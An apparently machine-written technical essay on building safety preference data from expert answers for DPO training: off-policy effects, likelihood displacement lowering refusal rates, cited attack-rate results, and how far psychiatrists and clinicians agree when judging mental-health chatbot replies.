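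Pan and colleagues think it unreasonable to expect a model to do much better than its chosen answers, but under their formula it can when $\beta$ is small. In the example where half of the chosen answers ask about the strength, $\beta = 1$ gives a model that asks half the time. At the more usual $\beta = 0.1$, the formula raises the ratio to the tenth power, and the model asks almost every time. Real training stops long before that point, but it moves the model in the same direction, as it does with the headings.

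The two groups disagree about what matters most. Geng and colleagues find that once the chosen answers are not much worse than the model's own, the size of the difference between chosen and rejected answers has the most influence. The disagreement probably comes partly from how the groups measured improvement. Better chosen answers gave Pan's models large gains on AlpacaEval 2, but only about three points on a test of general knowledge and one on mathematics, and Geng's average consists mostly of tests like the last two.

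Whether weak answers help with dose questions depends on how they differ. If the larger of two small models asks about the bottle a bit more often, a developer can train that behaviour for almost nothing. If both models guess a volume, the pair doesn't teach the model to ask, and someone who knows about the two strengths has to add the question. As the 81 headings suggest, the model could also learn to put a warning in every sentence if every chosen answer has one more safety warning than the rejected one.

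### Why a model learns badly from someone else's text

To see why an expert's unfamiliar wording is a problem for DPO, it helps to look at the direction in which training moves the model's weights for one pair:

$$-\nabla_\theta L = \beta\, \sigma(\hat r_r - \hat r_c)\,\big[g_c - g_r\big]$$

Here $\hat r_c$ is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio of the chosen answer's new probability to its old one, and $\hat r_r$ is the same for the rejected answer. The gradient $g_c$ is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the logarithm of the chosen answer's probability fastest, and $g_r$ is the matching direction for the rejected answer. The term in brackets pushes the chosen answer's probability up and the rejected answer's down. The factor in front of the brackets starts at half of $\beta$ and shrinks as $\hat r_c - \hat r_r$ grows, whether because the chosen answer has become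 more probable or because the rejected one has become less probable.

The factor can therefore shrink before the model has learned anything from the expert. If the rejected answer has 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) and training lowers the probability of each by about a quarter, the factor falls to less than a tenth of its starting value. The pair then has hardly any influence on training, even if the pharmacist's answer is no more likely than before.

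The pharmacist's answer also starts from a very low probability. Suppose the model gives each token of its own answer a typical probability of one half, and each token of the pharmacist's answer one fifth (perplexities of 2 and 5). Over 100 tokens, the model's answer is then about $10^{40}$ times as likely as the pharmacist's. DPO's loss depends only on relative changes in probability. Doubling the probability of the pharmacist's answer therefore lowers the loss as much as doubling that of a common answer would, even though the model still never writes the pharmacist's answer.

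*3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2024) describes a further imbalance. The loss depends more strongly on the rejected answer's probability than on the chosen one's, by a factor of $\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)/\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)$. If the chosen answer has a probability of 0.12 and the rejected one 0.02, that factor is six, and it grows as training succeeds. When the rejected answer's probability is close to zero, the loss hardly depends on the chosen answer's probability. The two answers usually share many tokens, so lowering the probability of the rejected answer tends to lower that of the chosen one too, and probability moves to answers outside the pair. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) also finds that rejected answers dominate the loss, and proposes a version of DPO that limits their influence.

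Training takes longer to push a rejected answer's probability to zero if the model was likely to give that answer at the start, which is an argument for taking rejected answers from the model itself. Yan and colleagues tested this first on a toy network with four prompts and ten possible answers, and then on mathematics with two language models from the Chinese company Baichuan, which have 13 and 33 billion parameters. For the on-policy pairs, GPT-4 picked the best and worst of eight attempts by the model. For the off-policy pairs, the chosen answers were the dataset's worked solutions, and the rejected answers came from an older and weaker model.

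| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | 13B: share scoring 4 or 5 out of 5 | 33B: share scoring 4 or 5 out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | No DPO | 42.5% | 53.2% |
| From the model | From the model | 47.1% | 54.8% |
| Worked solution | From the model | 43.4% | 51.4% |
| From the model | From another model | 41.6% | 53.9% |
| Worked solution | From another model | 37.7% | 54.6% |

The pairs most like expert-written ones have a worked solution as the preferred answer and the model's own mistake as the rejected answer. Yan and colleagues call this combination detrimental, but it raised the 13B model's score slightly and lowered the 33B model's by about two points. Pairs in which the model wrote both answers gave the best results at both sizes, though at 33B they were barely ahead of pairs in which it wrote neither. The theory fits the 13B results better than the 33B results.

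Timing may also matter. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM* (2025) describes experiments with two rounds of DPO, using off-policy and on-policy answers in all four possible orders. It explains the results by dividing training into an early stage, when off-policy answers work better, and a later stage, when on-policy answers do. If this also holds for safety data, a developer should use the pharmacist's answers early, while the model still lacks the behaviour.

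### Human-written refusals at Bilibili

The Chinese video platform Bilibili directly compared human-written and self-generated refusals while training a chat model with 1.9 billion parameters, and dropped the human-written ones (Li, Zhang and colleagues, *Index SLM Technical Report*, July 2026). For unsafe requests, it first used a human-written refusal from a curated collection as the chosen answer and the model's own response as the rejected one. It then tried instructing the model to refuse and using that refusal as the chosen answer.

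Li and colleagues kept the second method, self-generated refusals. The human-written refusals had high perplexity, and they say that training on them made the model refuse too much and caused catastrophic forgetting, the loss of abilities it had before. The self-generated refusals had neither effect.

This is what we would expect from the arithmetic above, but it is weak evidence about experts. The report gives no figures for refusals or forgetting and includes no safety evaluation. It also doesn't state that domain experts wrote the refusals, and its one example suggests otherwise. The example is a question about how to create a harmful computer virus. The human-written answer apologises, declines to answer for now and invites another question. The model's refusal explains what viruses do, mentions that spreading them is illegal and suggests ways to protect a computer.

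The two refusals therefore differ in content as well as in source. The stock apology fits any request, so a model could easily learn to give it to everyone. A security specialist's refusal would probably look more like the model's refusal. The comparison is a good reason not to buy stock refusals. It is also a reason to check the perplexity of an expert's answers before training on them, a check that takes almost no compute.

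### Safety data from one model and from several

*More is Less*, by Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one behind *HelpSteer3*, provides much better numbers. They trained six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Each model went through SFT on a mixture of general and safety data, then DPO on pairs for the same 10,000 safety prompts. Only the source of the answers varied. To test the models, they had GPT-4o rate the reply to each of 100 harmful requests from 1 to 5, and they counted a 5, the most harmful rating, as a successful attack.

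| Model | Both answers from the model, ranked by a reward model | Original human-labelled pairs | Human-selected answer over the model's own | GPT-4o's answer over the model's own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 10% | 22% | 51% | 53% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16% | 27% | 64% | 56% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 1% | 4% | 31% | 30% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 3% | 25% | 56% | 52% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 27% | 35% | 69% | 66% |
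| Qwen 2.5 7B | 29% | 41% | 68% | 66% |

Llama 3.1 8B averaged between 56% and 58% on general benchmarks whichever source it trained on, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have missed a fourfold difference in successful attacks.

Wang and colleagues conclude that a model may not need expensive human data to become safe. Their results may not apply to expert-written pairs, even though those also compare the model's own answer with one from another source. Language models wrote the "human-selected" answers for a public safety dataset, and people only picked the better of two, which may still have been poor.

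The middle columns of the table are more informative for a developer with expert answers. The human-selected answers and the original human-labelled pairs have the same chosen answers, taken from the same dataset. Attack rates were 4–41% with the original rejected answers and 31–69% with the model's own answers as the rejected ones. So using chosen answers that the model didn't write can't fully explain the high attack rates. The rejected answer made a large difference here, which is the opposite of what Pan and colleagues found on general tasks.

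Wang and colleagues think that when GPT-4o writes the chosen answers, the model learns to separate them from the rejected ones by style, and so may learn little about safety. With these pairs, the training loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, and a linear classifier could tell chosen from rejected answers nearly perfectly. Attack rates were lowest when the pairs were moderately hard for the classifier to separate. When the pairs were very hard to separate, the two answers may have differed too little for the model to learn from them.

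Obvious clues such as length, formatting and relevance were not the cause. In one set of controls, matching the average length of the answers changed the attack rate from 51% to 49%, removing odd formatting raised it to 60%, and matching the answers for relevance left it at 53%. Comparing word counts before training is therefore not enough. Training a small classifier on a pilot batch of a few hundred pairs would be a better check.

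Part of the gap also has a simpler explanation. In the two right-hand columns, the model's own answer was marked as rejected by default, and nobody checked that it was worse. These models had just been through safety training, so some of their answers were probably decent refusals, and DPO trained the models not to give them. An expert who reviews each pair would catch those cases. The remaining risk for expert-written pairs is the shortcut, since a classifier could presumably tell a pharmacist's prose from a chatbot's just as easily.

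Finally, the ranking depends on how successful attacks are counted. Wang and colleagues also report an older measure that checks replies for refusal phrases. On that measure, the models that learned only from their own answers were no longer consistently the safest. For Llama 2 trained this way, the attack rate was 66%, compared with 10% by GPT-4o's ratings. GPT-4o's ratings are probably the better guide, because a reply without a refusal phrase can still be harmless, but they cover only 100 requests per model.

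### When training lowers the chosen answer

Training only on the model's own answers doesn't guarantee safety either, because DPO can make both answers in a pair less likely. The effect of this likelihood displacement, described earlier, depends heavily on which answers become more likely instead.

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) showed that DPO can make the preferred answer less likely, even when answers are one word long. They gave small models a statement to agree or disagree with, and used DPO to train them to prefer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.65 to a low of 0.44 in Gemma 2B, and from 0.85 to 0.01 in OLMo 1B. "Yes" was among the words that became more likely. This happened whether or not the models had first gone through SFT on the preferred word.

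A made-up example shows how this can happen. Inside a model, each word corresponds to a long list of numbers. Suppose each list has only two numbers, the first for disagreement and the second for plainness, and that "No" is (2, 1), "Never" is (3, 0) and "Yes" is (−2, 1). Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" pushes it in the direction of "No" minus "Never", which is (−1, 1). Multiplying each of a word's numbers by the matching number in (−1, 1) and adding the results shows how much the push helps that word. "Yes" gets 3, "No" gets −1 and "Never" gets −3. Both answers express disagreement, so most of it cancels out in the subtraction, and the remaining push happens to favour "Yes". Training also pushes directly in favour of "No", which the example leaves out, but in practice that push is sometimes too weak to make up the difference.

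The same thing can happen with refusals. Razin and colleagues took unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, a test of whether models refuse harmful requests, and had each model generate two answers to every prompt. A judge model ranked refusals above non-refusals, and a reward model broke ties. The training aimed only to make the models refuse more, not to keep them helpful, but Gemma-2B-IT's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct's fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The drops on held-out prompts were similar.

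Over 70% of those pairs contained two refusals. DPO trained the models to prefer the slightly better refusal, but probability shifted to answers that complied with the request. Pairs with two non-refusals had the same effect.

Models wrote both answers in these pairs, so the experiment doesn't directly test expert writing. But the answers in a near-miss pair are also very similar, because the rejected one is a copy of the chosen one with a mistake added. If the careful paracetamol answer became less likely, some of its probability could shift to an answer that gives another wrong volume.

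Shared wording doesn't necessarily cause the problem, though. Razin and colleagues developed a measure that compares the model's internal representations of the two answers, and its ranking matched the severity of displacement exactly on UltraFeedback. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict displacement. A near-miss pair may therefore be harmless if the model represents the mistake very differently from the correct version. A developer can calculate the measure for each pair with a single pass through the model, and should do so before training on thousands of near misses.

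### Pairs that are too difficult

Experts tend to write about difficult cases, partly because developers ask them to. Gao and colleagues found that training on the most difficult pairs lowered the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 9.4%. To measure difficulty, they trained models on half of a dataset and calculated the DPO loss on the other half. A high loss means a model with similar training still gets the pair wrong. Leaving out the most difficult half of UltraFeedback improved results for all four models they tested.

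The drop remained when Gao and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected answers in the 40% most difficult pairs, which suggests that wrong labels did not cause it. Changing the learning rate did not help either, but using a larger model did. A model with 3 billion parameters did best with the easiest 64% of a small, high-quality dataset, and one with 14 billion did best with the easiest 81%. The largest chatbots can probably use harder pairs than the models in this section's experiments, none of which had more than 33 billion parameters.

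Applying this filter to safety data without reading what it removes would be risky. A pair can have a high loss because it is too subtle for the model, or because it is unlike anything else in the dataset. A few hundred dose questions among 40,000 ordinary chats could look difficult just because they are unlike the rest, and the filter would delete the most expensive pairs. Ranking the dose questions only against one another would avoid some of this problem.

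### What a developer can do about it

The simplest remedy is SFT on the expert's answers before DPO, which makes the model more likely to produce those answers and so brings them closer to on-policy text. Pan's evidence suggests that SFT alone may also provide most of the benefit. Geng's experiments with weak answers show that it works only if the expert's answers are better than what the model already writes. SFT before DPO is not enough to prevent displacement, which still occurred in Razin's one-word experiment. Keeping an SFT term in the loss during DPO is safer, and in the refusal experiment it prevented the drop in refusals.

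Refusal rates rose more than with the SFT term when Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs whose answers were least alike by their measure. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but beyond that refusal rates fell again. Such a filter is affordable when models write the pairs. If experts write them at $186 each, keeping one in twenty would raise the price to about $3,700 per pair kept.

The developer could keep the pharmacist's answer and replace only the rejected one. The search for prompts has already produced many bad answers to the same question, perhaps hundreds, so the developer could choose one that the model represents differently from the pharmacist's. This should lower the risk of displacement, though Razin and colleagues tested removing pairs, not replacing the rejected answers.

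Having experts edit the model's answer instead of writing their own is probably the most promising option. If a pharmacist adds the question about the bottle and deletes the guess, most of the tokens are still the model's. The edited answer has a low perplexity and sounds like the model, so there are fewer differences in style that training could use as a shortcut. At $125 an hour, ten minutes of editing and five of review come to about $51 per usable pair, a little over a quarter of the price of a pair with an answer written from scratch.

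However, an edited answer can be very similar to its original, and displacement is worst for similar pairs. A developer could instead pair the edited answer with a different bad answer from the same model, which keeps the style constant and makes the content more distinct. This approach fits the evidence from both *More is Less* and *Unintentional Unalignment*, but neither paper tested it with expert edits, and Geng and colleagues list light human edits of weak answers as future work. It would be sensible to test the approach on a few hundred pairs before committing to it.

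A developer can also use the expert's text to train a reward model, which scores answers. The reward model doesn't have to write the pharmacist's answer, so it doesn't matter how unlikely the wording is. Yan and colleagues show that reward-model training also avoids DPO's imbalance, because it pushes one answer's score up as strongly as it pushes the other's down. If the two paracetamol answers score 2.0 and 0.5, both pushes have a strength of 0.18. In their experiments, the reward model's accuracy rose more steadily than that of a DPO model trained on the same data. Reinforcement learning with a reward model also beat DPO on most measures of writing poems and slogans, for example by 0.78 to 0.70 on the content of slogans. However, writing poems with strict rules is very different from giving medical advice, so these results may not carry over.

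If a pharmacist wrote every chosen answer and the model wrote every rejected one, a reward model may also take the shortcut and learn to recognise pharmacists' prose. It would then be of little use for ranking the model's own answers, because none of them read like a pharmacist's. Expert-labelled pairs of model-written answers avoid this problem and cost about $17 per pair. A reward model trained on them could rank the model's own answers, which is how Wang and colleagues obtained their lowest attack rates. But if the model's answers never include a question about the bottle, the developer first needs to do some SFT on answers that do.

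## Whether experts agree, and whether their preferences track safety

If two psychiatrists would choose different replies to the same suicidal user, a $17 expert label mostly reflects which psychiatrist was hired. How often experts disagree depends heavily on how the developer asks the question. In one recent study, three psychiatrists who rated the same answers barely agreed, while in another, six clinicians agreed fairly well. Clinicians also prefer answers for reasons other than safety, though they seldom prefer one they consider less safe. All of this evidence comes from experts who rated or compared model-written answers. Experts who write answers presumably disagree too, but their disagreement is easy to miss because usually only one expert answers each prompt.

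### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

The most pessimistic evidence comes from Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*. They wrote prompts from imaginary users with problems such as depression, psychosis and addiction, varying how severe the problem was and how openly the user described it. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 of them. Three certified psychiatrists then scored all 360 answers from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model wrote each one. Before starting, the psychiatrists spent 90 minutes together going over the scales and practising on examples.

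The main measure of agreement was the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers:

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma_a^2}{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_r^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

Here $\sigma_a^2$ is the variance between answers, $\sigma_r^2$ is the variance between strict and lenient raters, and $\sigma_e^2$ is the remaining variance, including disagreements about particular answers. An ICC of 1 means the raters always give the same score. By a common convention, an ICC below 0.40 is poor and one of 0.75 or more is excellent.

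Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement between raters with what chance would produce:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement between scores for the same answer, and $D_e$ is the disagreement between scores drawn at random from all answers. An alpha of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance-level agreement, and a negative value means the raters disagree more than chance would predict.

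| Factor | ICC, one psychiatrist | ICC, average of three | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | −0.203 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | −0.014 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | −0.001 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 0.067 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 0.435 | −0.024 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 0.062 |
| Practical next steps | 0.274 | 0.532 | 0.131 |
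| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.209 |

The psychiatrists agreed least on the three factors closest to safety. "Boundaries" covers how clearly an answer states an AI's limits and when the user needs a professional.

Averaging ratings from several experts improves reliability, but slowly. If a single rater's ICC is $\rho$, the average of $k$ similar raters has an ICC of $k\rho/(1+(k-1)\rho)$. The ICC for all factors together was 0.269, so reaching 0.75 would take nine psychiatrists. For boundaries it would take 32.

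The psychiatrists also disagreed more on some topics than on others. On average, a score lay 0.602 points from the mean of the three when an answer risked reinforcing hallucinations, 0.598 when it risked supporting suicidal thoughts and 0.566 for self-harm. The lowest figure was 0.461, for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The differences between topics are small on a five-point scale, although the one between suicide and ADHD is unlikely to be due to chance. The extreme cases are more worrying, because the six answers with the widest disagreement all concerned suicide or self-harm.

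In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists gave quite different reasons for their scores. Expert A first asked whether an answer could hurt someone, and generally passed it if it couldn't. Expert B worried about answers that were safe but so cold that the user would close the chat and not try again. Expert C wanted answers to take account of the user's culture, and gave a high score for boundaries only if the answer included a reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional.

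Few answers did so, and C gave 332 of the 360 a score of 2 for boundaries, including 163 of the 170 that A scored 4. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the two hold different and equally defensible views about what an AI should do in mental health. That is probably true, but A and C may also have disagreed about how literally to take the rubric. It reserves a 4 for answers with a "clear role statement". C kept closer to that wording, while A was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

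C apparently found the answers the least adequate but also the least dangerous. C's average scores for the severity and likelihood of harm were 4.73 and 4.78, the highest of the three raters, on scales where 5 means no harm. Jafari and colleagues treat these scores as a sign that C saw more danger, which contradicts their own scales.

### How much three raters can show

Three psychiatrists can't represent their profession, and Jafari and colleagues call their result an existence proof that needs replication. They also chose the three for their different backgrounds, which probably increased the disagreement. Because only one psychiatrist represented each outlook, we can't tell whether their differences came from their schools of psychiatry or from personal habits. Each psychiatrist rated each answer only once, so we don't know how often they would have changed their ratings a week later.

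The statistics also overstate how much the psychiatrists would disagree on preference pairs. Suppose one psychiatrist scores three answers 3, 4 and 5, and another scores them 2, 3 and 4. The ICC is only 0.67, although both would pick the same winner from every pair. Alpha can be even lower. If one rater gave every answer a 4 and another gave every answer a 2, two scores for the same answer would always differ, while two scores drawn at random from the full set would differ about half the time. Alpha would then be about −1, although the raters never disagreed about which answer was better. The −0.203 for boundaries therefore doesn't mean that the psychiatrists ranked answers in opposite orders.

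The answers also differed little in safety. The psychiatrists' average harm scores were between 3.9 and 4.8 out of 5, so most answers were fairly safe. The same psychiatrists would probably have had a much higher ICC if the set had also included a hundred very harmful answers.

The scores for boundaries are still not useful for training. If a developer paired the answers at random, C would have given both answers a 2 in about 85% of the pairs, and so would have had no preference between them.

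*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed a much larger dataset of 60,896 yes/no judgements by 186 physicians about whether AI answers met particular medical criteria. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Physicians' general strictness explained only 2.4% of the variation in judgements, and the choice of criterion explained 15.8%. The other 81.8% depended on the case.

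This suggests that, unlike A and C on boundaries, most doctors don't differ in strictness by a constant amount. But the 81.8% could include differences in outlook that appear only in certain cases, such as when a doctor is strict about emergency referrals and relaxed about everything else. Most cases had only two graders, too few to distinguish such patterns from inconsistency.

Borgohain and Mariathas also found that the odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when a prompt lacked context or was ambiguous as when it was clear. The odds hardly changed when the medical answer itself was uncertain. Two pharmacists judging "Give her 10 ml" may disagree because each imagines a different bottle, and Jafari's Expert B made the same point about patients. Developers can fill in the missing details, but this would reduce disagreement only a little, since missing details explain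 about 3% of the variation in it. It could also make the example useless for teaching the model to ask for those details.

### Six clinicians who mostly agreed

The most encouraging result comes from VERA-MH, a test of how chatbots respond to suicidal users. To validate it, Bentley, Belli and colleagues had licensed clinicians rate simulated conversations between chatbots and users played by other language models (*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, 2026). The clinicians agreed with each other at a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77. When GPT-4o rated the same conversations with the same rubric, it agreed with the clinicians' consensus at an alpha of 0.81.

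| | Jafari and colleagues | Bentley and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | Three psychiatrists with different backgrounds | Six clinicians from one company, three per conversation |
| Material | 360 single answers | 90 conversations of up to 20 turns |
| Judgement | Eight factors, each scored from 1 to 5 | Five dimensions, each placed in one of four categories using a form with 30 items |
| Preparation | One 90-minute session | Training and practice, then feedback after every 30 conversations |
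| Overall alpha | 0.147 | 0.77 |

The rubric probably accounts for much of the difference. Clinicians using VERA-MH record specific behaviour, such as whether the chatbot asked directly about suicidal thoughts, instead of rating how good an answer's boundaries are from 1 to 5. The rubric also settles the question that divided experts A and C. Clinicians are supposed to rate a chatbot's failure to remind the user it is an AI as "suboptimal but low potential for harm", even if they privately consider the omission dangerous or trivial.

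Having fewer categories may help too. In *CQA-Eval*, a study of how to rate long clinical answers, researchers merged a five-point scale into three points because the finer distinctions added variability without adding value. (*CQA-Eval* (2025) cites earlier work with the same result.)

But the two studies differ in so many ways that we can't credit the rubric with all of the improvement. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company behind VERA-MH, and Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that shared training and attitudes to risk may have raised agreement. Every member of the research team worked for the company and held equity in it, and the company paid for the study. The study went through peer review, and the ratings and code are public, so outsiders can check the calculations, but outside clinicians would still need to repeat the ratings.

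Even in these favourable conditions, some disagreements were severe. The most common one, at 27.5% of the total, was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm". This is partly because the worst item on the form determines the rating for the whole dimension, so two clinicians who disagree about a single sentence can give ratings at opposite ends of the scale.

A consensus of three people is less affected by individual inconsistency than one person's ratings, so it is easier to agree with. The difference between 0.81 and 0.77 therefore doesn't show that GPT-4o was a better judge than a clinician. *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from chatbots, gives the same warning about its own AI judges. When Bentley and colleagues counted GPT-4o as one more rater alongside the clinicians, alpha was 0.76, almost the same as without it.

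### What agreement says about being right

A developer cares about agreement mainly because it offers a clue to accuracy. With some strong assumptions, we can calculate one from the other. Suppose two experts make yes/no judgements about whether an answer is safe, each is right with probability $p$, and their mistakes are independent and equally likely in both directions. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

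$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.74$$

The 74% is the middle of the 71–77% that OpenAI reported for its clinicians. Solving for $p$ gives 0.85, so each expert is right about 85% of the time. (The equation has a second solution, 0.15, because two experts who are nearly always wrong also agree with each other.) A majority of three is right when all three are, or when exactly two are:

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p) = 0.94$$

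Two more experts would therefore cut the errors from 15% to 6%, for three times the price.

That looks like a reasonable purchase, but the two extra experts could add nothing, because the same 74% agreement can arise in other ways. Suppose that 48% of the cases are so clear that every expert gets them right, and the rest are so hard that each expert can only guess, with an even chance of being right. Two experts then agree on all of the clear cases and half of the hard ones, which is again 74%. Each expert is also right 74% of the time, and so is a majority of three, because the majority still has only an even chance of being right on the hard cases.

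Alternatively, suppose 85% of psychiatrists think a chatbot need not remind users that it is an AI, 15% think it must, and each applies their own view without mistakes. Two chosen at random will agree 74% of the time. A majority of three will take the more common view in 94% of cases, whether or not that view is better for users.

| Cause of the disagreement | One expert is right | A majority of three is right |
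|---|---|---|
| Independent mistakes | 85% | 94% |
| Some clear cases, some coin tosses | 74% | 74% |
| Two outlooks, and the common one is right | 85% | 94% |
| Two outlooks, and the rare one is right | 15% | 6% |

In the last row, extra experts make the labels worse. Jafari and colleagues found something like these two outlooks, while the HealthBench results look more like a mixture of clear and difficult cases. A developer should not assume that three votes are 94% accurate in either situation.

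A majority vote can easily mislead, as in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), where two independent clinicians and the author each labelled the same 50 AI answers. The author agreed with one clinician on 47 of them, but the two clinicians agreed with each other only moderately, with a kappa of 0.47 (kappa is another measure of agreement beyond chance). A majority vote of the three would mostly have repeated the author's opinion, so the study used the two clinicians as its main reference. A developer could have the same problem if its policy writer also sits on the review panel.

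### Whether clinicians prefer the safer answer

Agreement among experts would be of little use if they were judging something other than safety. A preference label records only which answer the expert preferred, and a clinician may prefer an answer because it is thorough or well organized.

In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) studied whether clinicians prefer safer answers, using 26,804 comparisons from MOOVE, a platform where clinicians compare answers without knowing which models wrote them. More than 736 clinicians from over 28 countries took part, and they also scored answers from −2 to +2 on criteria such as harmlessness and accuracy. Of these comparisons, 5,168 had all the data needed to check whether the preferred answer also received the higher safety scores.

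| Criterion | Preferred answer scored higher | Tie | Preferred answer scored lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |
| Handling of uncertainty | 54.7% | 41.3% | 4.0% |
| Clinical reasoning | 58.5% | 39.1% | 2.4% |

Elhassan and colleagues add the last two columns and correctly report that 39% to 46% of votes, depending on the criterion, carried no positive safety signal. The results are still much more reassuring than the paper's title suggests. Nearly all of those votes were ties, and when a clinician did score one answer as more harmless, they preferred that answer 93% of the time. For accuracy, the figure was 97%.

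The agreement between preferences and scores may be overstated, because the same clinician gave both. Someone who has just chosen an answer has a reason to score it well, and an independent reviewer might find more contradictions. A tie can also mean that both answers were safe or that both were dangerous.

Ties still affect training. In 10,000 pairs like these, about 5,400 would teach the model to be less harmful, 400 would teach it to be more harmful, and the 4,200 ties would teach it something else. In the MOOVE data, this probably includes length, since preferred answers were systematically longer. Scores for surface features (length, clarity and completeness) predicted preferences slightly better than scores for accuracy and harmlessness did, but the two sets of scores overlap heavily. Completeness can affect safety, since an answer about paracetamol that leaves out the question about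 the bottle is both incomplete and unsafe.

Clinicians on another platform gave similar reasons for their choices. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,571 preferences from clinicians who had typed in their own questions. Only 153 came with a reason, and about a third of those reasons concerned depth and detail, while about a fifth concerned accuracy. Preferred answers had a median length of 4,386 characters, compared with 3,804 for the others. But when Wu and colleagues adjusted for length, formatting and citations, the ranking of the models hardly changed. This suggests that style doesn't decide which model clinicians like best overall, though it could still decide many individual pairs.

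Elhassan and colleagues also compare whole models, but that evidence is much weaker. The most preferred model had harmful failures in 18.0% of its ratings, the second most preferred in 7.2%, and the third in 5.0%, the lowest rate of all. Across the 12 models in their table, preference and failure rates are almost unrelated (a rank correlation of about 0.06), although the paper reports a fairly strong correlation of −0.64. The models also faced different tasks, so their failure rates depend partly on what clinicians asked them. Some had to interpret images of heart traces, an area in which about 90% of answers failed on accuracy or harmlessness, while others were never given one.

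### One writer's outlook

When experts label pairs, a developer can check for disagreement by paying a second expert to label the same pair. When experts write the pairs, there is normally only one expert's version of each, so there is nothing to compare. Expert C's reply to a suicidal user will include a reminder that the model is an AI, while Expert A's may not. Either reply would go into the dataset as the correct one, and no agreement statistic would show that the two experts follow different standards.

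Hiring writers who disagree can push a model towards one side's view instead of a compromise. Suppose the model reminds users that it is an AI in 10% of its answers, and the rejected answers come from the model itself. If four writers in ten share C's view, 40% of the chosen answers contain the reminder. Reminders are then four times as common among the chosen answers as among the rejected ones, while answers without a reminder are two-thirds as common. Under the formula from Pan and colleagues, DPO at the usual $\beta = 0.1$ would push the model towards including the reminder almost every time.

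A minority of writers can set the standard for the model because their habit distinguishes the chosen answers from the rejected ones. The developer may not notice for a while, since each answer looks fine to the person who wrote it.

The reviewer is unlikely to catch this. A psychiatrist who would never include the reminder may well approve an answer that has one, because it isn't wrong. To find such differences, the developer has to ask two or three experts to answer the same prompts independently. At about $190 per pair, a second set of pairs for 50 prompts would cost roughly $9,500, or 2% of a $500,000 contract.

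### Policies, tie-breaks and separate scores

The obvious remedy is a shared policy, and the VERA-MH results suggest that it can work. If the policy states when a chatbot must remind users that it is an AI, experts A and C can both follow it without changing their minds. This still requires a value judgement, but whoever writes the policy makes it instead of dozens of writers, which at least makes it visible and easy to change.

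However, a policy can't settle everything in advance. Jafari's psychiatrists worked from written descriptions of every score and still disagreed. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the choice of criterion explained at most 7% of the variation in disagreement, so rewording the criteria might not help much. A policy probably works better for things a writer can do or leave out, such as giving a crisis number, than for qualities like warmth.

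Adjudication, in which the experts discuss a disputed case or a senior colleague decides it, can settle a question of fact such as a dose. Jafari and colleagues doubt that it would have helped their psychiatrists. As Expert B told them, "There's no blood test for a good response." The researchers also worry that longer discussions would produce conformity instead of better judgement. That objection is fair if the aim is to measure what psychiatrists think, but a developer who needs a consistent dataset may be content with conformity, as long as nobody later presents it as the profession's independent view.

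Paying more experts to rate each case may also change few labels. In the VERA-MH study, one psychologist and two counsellors or therapists rated each conversation. The psychologist dissented in only seven of the 113 two-to-one votes, compared with about 38 if all three had been equally likely to dissent. The final consensus matched the psychologist's rating in 443 of 450 cases, so the two additional clinicians changed seven labels. They also showed which cases were contentious, which may have been more useful than the changed labels.

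A developer could instead keep the disagreement in the data. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) describes a panel of physicians whose combined ratings settled most labels while preserving a record of where they had differed. In training a reward model, such a record can take the place of a simple winner. If two of three psychiatrists prefer the first answer, the loss for that pair becomes

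$$L = -\tfrac{2}{3}\log\sigma(d) - \tfrac{1}{3}\log\sigma(-d)$$

where $d$ is the first answer's score minus the second's. This loss is lowest when $d$ is 0.69, at which point the reward model gives the first answer a two-thirds chance of winning. With an ordinary label, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so the model learns to be far more certain than the psychiatrists were.

Jafari and colleagues propose that each expert declare a clinical outlook before starting, so that developers can see which ratings come from which outlook. For a crisis hotline, a developer could then give more weight to experts whose approach suits callers in danger. The developer of a general chatbot can't know who will use it next, and Jafari and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the right outlook during a conversation is an unsolved problem. Because the model has to send a single reply, training it on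 different outlooks without indicating when each applies may mean that two equally desperate users get different treatment by chance.

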